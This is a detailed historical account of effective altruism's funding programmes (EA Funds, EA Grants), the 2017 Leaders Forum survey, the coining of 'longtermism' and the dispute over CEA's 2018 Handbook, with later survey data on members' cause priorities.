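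CEA's trial of EA Funds lends Hoffman some support, since it mainly measured donations and approval. Three months was too short to count lives saved, but these measures could show only that people wanted the product. Hoffman had also been told that CEA was responding to demand. In early April, while CEA was still testing the funds, he found that Giving What We Can's website described them as the "highest impact option for donors". CEA changed "donors" to "most donors" and admitted that the site had not linked to the arguments for the funds or made clear that they did not suit everyone.

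Hoffman thought well of Beckstead and agreed that the far future mattered most. He wanted CEA to argue openly for trusting Beckstead, instead of attracting people with appeals about global poverty and then asking them to delegate their giving in general. This criticism fits the Long-Term Future Fund better than the global health fund, whose donors paid for the same malaria nets that GiveWell recommended to everyone.

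### EA Grants

Established charities were the easiest recipients for fund managers to find. In June 2017 CEA announced a second programme, EA Grants, for individuals with their own projects. Each could apply for up to £100,000 from a total of £500,000, part of which came from Open Philanthropy's grant to CEA. An earlier scheme for new projects, EA Ventures, had attracted few promising applicants and few donors.

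CEA received 722 applications for EA Grants. Three staff members immediately rejected 413 and scored the other 309 on the applicants' track record, values and plans, without seeing their names. They interviewed 63 people, most of them three times for ten minutes each, and then adjusted the scores. They chose 22 (CEA's year-end review counts 21 projects) and passed another 11 on to Open Philanthropy. The grants came to £369,924, or about £17,000 each, and CEA kept the remaining money for recipients who did well, according to *Effective Altruism Grants project update* (2017).

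The staff cared more about applicants' judgement and commitment to effective altruism than about detailed plans, because they could not supervise the projects closely. They had also invited applications for master's degrees and PhDs, but then found that CEA could not fund them under its charitable purposes.

#### What the grants cost to make

CEA's staff had spent about 740 hours on the round and expected to spend another 100. Dividing the full £500,000 by 840 hours gives about £600 granted per hour. They estimated that Open Philanthropy granted £20,000 per hour, more than 30 times as much, assuming it would take 25 hours to give away the same sum.

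The 25 hours, however, were for a single grant of £500,000. Open Philanthropy's rough guess was 13 to 75 hours per grant. At that pace, 22 small grants would have taken it 286 to 1,650 hours, and it would have given away between £1,750 and £300 per hour, a range that includes CEA's figure. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff confirmed that handling so many applications would take "substantially more than 25 hours", because a small grant does not take proportionately less work.

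CEA had other reasons to think the comparison was limited. It had spent much of its time setting up a system it could reuse, and individuals did not have an organisation's overheads. It valued its staff's time at about £56 an hour, which makes the 840 hours worth £47,000, or 13% of the money allocated. CEA estimated that a quarter of the projects would not have happened without the grants, and that the rest would have received less time. These were guesses by the people who had chosen the projects, and the grants' value depended on what the projects went on to achieve.

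#### Who got the money

Projects to build the EA community received 65% of the money and projects on the long-term future 33%. Global health and animal welfare got 1% each, or less than £4,000. CEA had not predicted such an extreme split. It said it had received fewer strong applications on global development than expected and had passed several promising ones on animals to Open Philanthropy. It also acknowledged that it was giving priority to the long-term future at the time and would have expected some tilt that way. Readers did not know how the 722 applications divided by cause, so they could not tell how much of the split was due to the judges rather than the applicants.

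The selection also favoured people the judges knew. CEA treated involvement in the community as evidence of commitment, and many of the best applicants were deeply involved, so conflicts of interest were common. One assessor had applied for a grant himself. CEA kept him out of discussions of his application and hid his score from him. It also replaced interviewers who had ties to a finalist. But candidates whom the staff knew well had one interview instead of three, so the applicants most at risk of being favoured got less fresh scrutiny.

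The grant that attracted most questions went to Oliver Habryka to rebuild LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. A reader thought £60,000, about a sixth of the money, sounded like a lot for a website. Others replied that the old site's code had taken years of work and that the new one needed editors and moderators as well as programmers. By December CEA counted the grant among the programme's early successes because people were using the site heavily.

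#### Delays and closure

CEA planned to give away about £2 million through EA Grants in 2018, but it seems to have fallen well short. A forum user later put one of that year's two rounds at about $850,000 and could find no total for the other.

Nicole Ross, who took over EA Grants in December 2018, found that CEA had treated it as a part-time job for staff with other duties. These staff had promised some grants verbally without recording them properly, and had not consistently checked what grants achieved. At least one recipient waited about a year for the money. Ross (2019) apologised for the "significant harm" that delays and poor communication had caused, including to people's finances and careers. By then CEA could usually pay within a month, but Ross doubted that the programme still added enough to what EA Funds could do. CEA closed it in 2020 and sent applicants to EA Funds.

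### EA Funds after 2017

In 2018 forum users complained that the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, was making hardly any grants, and CEA replaced the managers and promised regular grant rounds. One sceptic doubted that this would help, arguing that Beckstead would already have found projects to fund if there were any that the fund could support and Open Philanthropy could not. But Beckstead had other money to draw on, as the first grant showed, and the new managers probably had less. By June 2019 teams, each with a chair, ran the funds, according to *Changes to EA Funds management teams June 2019* (2019).

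EA Funds became independent of CEA's management in December 2020, as Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer announced in *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* (2020). It moved over $35 million in 2022. In 2023, *EA Funds organisational update* announced that two of the funds would distance themselves further from Open Philanthropy, whose employees still had close knowledge of parts of their work. EA Funds rejoined CEA in 2025, after Caleb Parikh and colleagues announced the merger in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

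The Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to close it in 2026, after it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explained that other funders now supported AI safety, that the managers had other work they valued more, and that their favourite grants often created legal difficulties for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, partly through a new funding platform started by Habryka, who had become one of the fund's managers.

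The other $0.9 million or so went to its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which makes small early grants under a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The old managers had preferred part-time grant evaluators who spent most of their time on the kind of work they funded. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* took the Animal Welfare Fund as its model and credited that fund's recent success mainly to its full-time leader. The Animal Welfare Fund's annual fundraising had grown from roughly $3 million to $10 million. The community fund, now the EA Infrastructure Fund, was also looking for a full-time head in 2026. The Global Health and Development Fund still followed GiveWell's recommendations.

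## The Leaders Forum survey, the word "longtermism" and the Handbook dispute

In August 2017, six months after EA Funds opened, a few dozen people from EA organisations met in Oakland, California, for CEA's second Leaders Forum. In a survey taken mostly at the meeting, a large majority of those who compared the four funds ranked one of Beckstead's two funds first. Ordinary members were more likely to put global poverty first. CEA therefore had to decide whose priorities to present to newcomers. In 2018, many members thought its new Handbook had presented the wrong ones.

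### What the leaders said

CEA held the first Leaders Forum in 2016 so that core members could coordinate and discuss strategy. It invited about 100 people, and 62 came. For 2017, CEA invited fewer people and focused on the movement itself, including its health, strategy and the risks it faced. About 37 people seem to have attended.

80,000 Hours published the survey results that November in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). There were 38 respondents, some of whom answered by email because their organisations had sent nobody to Oakland. Five respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, and three each at CEA, 80,000 Hours and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two worked at GiveWell and one at Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends global health charities.

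In the median answers, the Long-Term Future and EA Community funds were both 10 times as cost-effective as the Animal Welfare Fund and 20 times as cost-effective as the Global Health and Development Fund. But individual answers covered a 3,000-fold range, even after excluding the highest and lowest tenth.

80,000 Hours also counted how many people rated each fund the best, splitting a person's vote when they rated several funds equally best. The votes add up to 23, so 15 of the 38 respondents did not vote. Nine of the 23 voters were researchers who specialised in comparing causes.

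| Fund | Votes for "most cost-effective" | Votes from the nine researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 11.75 | 5.75 |
| EA Community | 6.75 | 2.75 |
| Global Health and Development | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Animal Welfare | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The 2017 EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement, had very different results. Of about 1,450 members, 601 (41%) called poverty the top priority. AI got 237 votes and other risks to the far future got 150. Together, these votes came from at most 27% of members, since some people may have chosen both.

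The leaders compared extra donations to particular funds, while the members rated whole causes. Someone could consistently call poverty the top priority and still think Beckstead's small fund had a better use for the next $1,000. But the difference in questions seems unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

### Whether to defer to them

80,000 Hours thought that donors who broadly accepted effective altruism should shift their views "quite a bit" towards the leaders'. It said the group included many of the cleverest, best-informed and longest-serving people in the movement. Most had started out in global development or animal welfare and later changed their minds. The nine researchers had much the same preferences as everyone else. 80,000 Hours also believed that people usually give too little weight to what others think.

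Jacy Reese, who had taken the survey and worked at the Sentience Institute, objected in a comment on 80,000 Hours' forum post. He sorted the 31 respondents with a listed employer by their organisation's cause and counted 14 in movement building and similar work, 12.5 in the far future, 3 in poverty and 1.5 in animals, with his own organisation split between two causes. He wrote that nobody should be surprised by the result, given that sample.

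Reese himself prioritized the far future, and the survey made him more worried that he did so because of groupthink. If two leaders both rely on the same estimate of how many people might one day live, a poll counts one argument twice. He suggested asking leaders to rate the individual arguments instead.

Robert Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' research director, replied that he had looked for organisations that committed effective altruists had founded or now led, and that the Against Malaria Foundation did not qualify. He thought the main weakness was that GiveWell's staff had supplied one vote and no figures. One of the movement's largest organisations therefore had no influence on the median ratios. People who specialised in a single cause were also more likely to skip the question.

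80,000 Hours had published some reservations of its own. The answers partly measured trust in the fund managers, and Beckstead had less outside money for his causes than the other managers had for theirs, so an extra dollar might do more good with him. People whose job is to build the movement are also likely to favor building it.

The leaders' changes of mind are the best reason to defer to them, but the way respondents were chosen weakens that reason. Someone who had considered the long-term future and decided to stay in global health might well have gone to work for a charity that 80,000 Hours left out of the survey. The survey is good evidence of what people at the movement's central organisations believed, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

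The Centre for Effective Altruism later accepted part of this criticism. In *Mistakes we've made*, it wrote that over time it had disproportionately invited people from organisations concerned with global catastrophes or the long-term future, and should have stopped calling them the "EA Leaders". The event became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and the *Meta Coordination Forum* in 2022.

### A name for the view

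In August 2017 the leaders who favoured the Long-Term Future Fund had no agreed name for their outlook. MacAskill (2019) recalled in *'Longtermism'* that they usually described themselves as people interested in reducing existential risk. Toby Ord, who was writing a book on existential risk, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began looking for a better term.

MacAskill found the old phrase cumbersome and negative, and people tended to think "existential" meant only extinction. It also described a different group of people than "longtermism" did. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century may want to prevent it purely for the sake of people alive now. People who care a great deal about the distant future may instead want to improve it by changing people's values or speeding up economic growth.

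In October 2017 MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism", which he defined as the view that the value of our actions today depends most on how they affect the very long-run future. The word spread quickly, but most documents from 2017 still use "long-term future" or "far future". The EA Survey used "far future", and one reader asked for "long-term future" instead because they thought "far future" made the view sound stranger than it was. Another reader thought "long-term future" was a vague and dishonest label for global catastrophic risks.

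By 2019 MacAskill wanted a weaker definition, in which longtermism meant that people in the future matter as much as people today, that society neglects them, and that we should do something about it. He renamed the original idea "strong longtermism". His reasons were largely practical. He guessed that most people would find the weaker view attractive, while even supporters of the stronger one found it unintuitive. Environmentalists say that protecting the environment is important without saying it always matters most, and he struggled to think of philosophies that did make that kind of claim, apart from totalitarian Marxism and fascism. He also thought the world would get most of the benefit if people treated the long-run future as one important priority among others.

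Suppose a donor believes that future people matter as much as present ones and that governments neglect them. She gives a fifth of her donations to preventing engineered pandemics for their sake. She gives the rest to malaria nets, because she thinks the good we do for people alive today usually matters more than anything we can do for the distant future. She is a longtermist under the 2019 definition but not the 2017 one. She also qualifies under the wording MacAskill settled on in 2021, which makes improving the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time".

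The original definition also had a technical fault. If two actions each do 1,000 units of good in the very long run, but one does 10 units this century and the other does 50, nearly all the value of both lies in the distant future, yet the choice between them depends entirely on the next hundred years. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves therefore worked on a definition that compares options. They defined strong longtermism as the claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among the few with the best expected effects on the very long-run future, perhaps from 1,000 years onwards.

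### The second edition of the Handbook

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) released its new Handbook on 2 May 2018, according to its post *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (2018). Max Dalton edited the free e-book with Stefan Schubert, and it contains essays and adapted talks. It replaced the first *Effective Altruism Handbook*, which Ryan Carey edited in 2015, with an introduction by MacAskill and Peter Singer. CEA hoped that newcomers would use the new edition as a reference and that local groups would share it.

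The first comments on the EA Forum were mostly about typos and broken links. Stronger criticism began on Facebook and reached the forum two days later, in the comments on its copy of the announcement (Dalton, 2018). One reader calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes. Catherine Low had pointed out that more than half of the article on animals, and more than half of the one on global poverty, gave reasons to choose another cause, often the far future. The reader thought any newcomer would conclude that the community clearly considered AI the most important cause, when only 16% of respondents to the EA Survey had called it the top priority. Among respondents who worked full-time for non-profits, 11% chose AI and 44% chose poverty.

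Critics objected to the title as much as to the contents. They accepted that CEA was entitled to its opinions, but thought that calling the book the *Effective Altruism Handbook* made it seem to represent everyone in the movement. Some would have preferred "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism".

Dalton replied that AI needed more explanation because it was an unusual cause and easily misunderstood. CEA had commissioned the articles on poverty, animals and the long-term future together, and each included reasons not to support its cause. He said the aim was to show the assumptions behind every choice. This is a fair defence of the individual articles, but the AI articles, which were mostly conference talks, did not follow that plan. The day before the criticism reached the forum, Dalton had also told a reader that CEA's "current best guess" favoured work on the long-term future, and that this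 explained what the editors had included.

### Counting the staff

Another commenter questioned whether the EA Survey was the right standard. They listed 17 organisations that had recently posted updates in the movement's newsletter and counted the staff of each by its main focus. Of 189 people, 124 (66%) worked at organisations focused on the far future, 42 (22%) at those focused on poverty and 23 (12%) at those focused on animals. The commenter argued that 45% for AI would not be far off if the Handbook were meant to reflect what full-time effective altruists worked on.

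Readers objected to the list. An effective altruist who worked on poverty for Oxfam or a government would not appear, because those employers had no reason to send updates to the newsletter. The count also left out The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, which described itself as founded on the principles of effective altruism. One reader thought it should include people who earned money in order to donate it.

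The result also depends heavily on the commenter's choice to class all the staff of Open Philanthropy, CEA and 80,000 Hours as working on the far future, though all three did work that served several causes. Without those 43 people, the far future's share falls to 81 out of 146, or 55%. Counting CEA's own staff is also a little circular, since critics were complaining that CEA favoured its own view.

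The commenter doubted that a headcount should decide how many pages each cause got, and argued that the most involved people favoured the far future, and AI in particular, because they had "better access to the balance of reason". 80,000 Hours had made the same argument for deference, and it has the same difficulty here, because people who disagree are less likely to take jobs at these organisations.

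### The apology and the revision that never came

Dalton apologised within days for how the poverty and animal articles had come across and for not consulting more people. He promised to state clearly that the Handbook was CEA's project. CEA changed some of the contents on 23 May. Dalton also planned to add several articles, including the Sentience Institute's summaries of questions about animal advocacy and David Roodman's research for GiveWell on whether deworming works.

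That summer, Savoie (2018) argued in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* that people would have reacted less strongly to the Handbook if it had not seemed part of a trend. He counted 11.5 hours of talks on existential risk at CEA's 2018 EA Global conference, against 4.5 on animals and 3 on global poverty. Amy Labenz, who ran the conference, classified the same talks differently and got 25% for AI and other catastrophic risks, 21% for animals and 14% for global health. Among other remedies, Savoie proposed a rule that anything presented as representing effective altruism should give each main cause at least 20% of the space.

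CEA replied in August, when Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe wrote that the Handbook revision was in progress. They were unsure whom CEA should represent. Following everyone who identified as an effective altruist might require it to cover issues that experts thought unimportant, while following the leaders might lead it to ignore what most members cared about. In the comments, Vaughan called longtermism an emerging "intellectual consensus". When a reader cited the EA Survey against this, Vaughan explained that he had meant something like opinion weighted by influence. Another reader predicted that any view CEA promoted would eventually become the consensus, because people who disliked it would leave.

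The revision did not appear. *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook* (Gaensbauer, 2019) raised the matter a year after the Handbook came out, and Aaron Gertler of CEA replied that he had consulted people with expertise in different causes but could not give a date. CEA later said that it had given the work lower priority because of a change of leadership and the launch of a new forum. Many members kept recommending MacAskill's 2015 book *Doing Good Better*.

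Dalton became CEA's executive director in October 2019. Soon afterwards he wrote that CEA had a history of "pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways", gave his own Handbook as an example, and said it was reasonable for people to be suspicious of CEA's judgement about causes. CEA also includes the Handbook on its page of mistakes, because the book appeared to represent the whole movement but gave the views of some of CEA's staff. On the same page, CEA admits that from late 2017 to early 2021, the reading list on EffectiveAltruism.org's homepage had articles on several long-term causes and none on global poverty.

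CEA eventually replaced the second edition with an online handbook, which it updated in May 2022. Three of its eight parts covered the long-term future and existential risk. Another was about whose welfare people neglect, and one presented criticisms of effective altruism.

### Had members changed their minds or left?

Data published in 2020 suggested that the leaders' priorities were more widely shared than they had seemed. The 2019 EA Survey had asked people to rate their involvement from 1 to 5, and *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* (Todd, 2020) compared the roughly 450 who chose 5 with people surveyed for the 2019 Leaders Forum. Of the most involved members, 48% considered a long-term cause most important and 24% a near-term one. The leaders wanted 54% of resources to go to long-term causes and 24% to near-term ones. Among members who rated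 their involvement at 3, the most popular causes were global poverty and climate change. Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours, concluded that the real divide was between the movement's core and its newer or less involved members.

Commenters pointed out that members who disagreed with longtermism might have left or stopped describing themselves as heavily involved. The survey's description of level 5 mentioned working at an EA organisation, which was harder for people with other priorities. Todd agreed that this could be a factor, but thought decisions should be based on the community as it was then.

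Many people do seem to have changed their minds. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization* reports that, of those in the 2019 survey who had switched causes, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. But most people who had left the movement would not have filled in the survey, so these figures can't show how many left.

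The argument returned in May 2022, when a forum user listed the Handbook, the reading list and the lopsided first round of EA Grants as signs that central organisations were promoting longtermism. Dalton apologised again and took personal responsibility for several of them. He said that most dated from 2017 and 2018, and that the mistake had often been labelling a project "EA" rather than running it at all. He now wanted CEA's materials to reflect the range of expert opinion, and guessed that 70 to 80% of that opinion favoured longtermist work or work on existential risk. He had tried to commission a survey of people who had spent over a year comparing causes, but it had not worked out.

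One reader, a committed longtermist, doubted that such a survey would settle anything, because it would be less likely to include someone who heard of effective altruism in 2013 and simply started earning money to give to the poor. The reader compared the survey to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists, since they are more likely than other philosophers to be believers.

Members' priorities have since moved closer to those of the Handbook. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss 2025) reported that 35% of respondents rated AI risk a top priority, 30% global health and poverty, and 21% animal welfare. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37% to near-term causes that help people, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. Highly involved members gave 39% to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among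 the others.

Support for AI work has grown without a matching rise in support for longtermism. Respondents were divided over whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, a claim close to MacAskill's 2017 definition of longtermism. Average agreement had fallen slightly since 2022. One reader suggested that people who expect dangerous AI within ten years don't need to appeal to the distant future. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI highly were still more likely to endorse the long-term view, and gave longtermist causes almost twice the share of resources.
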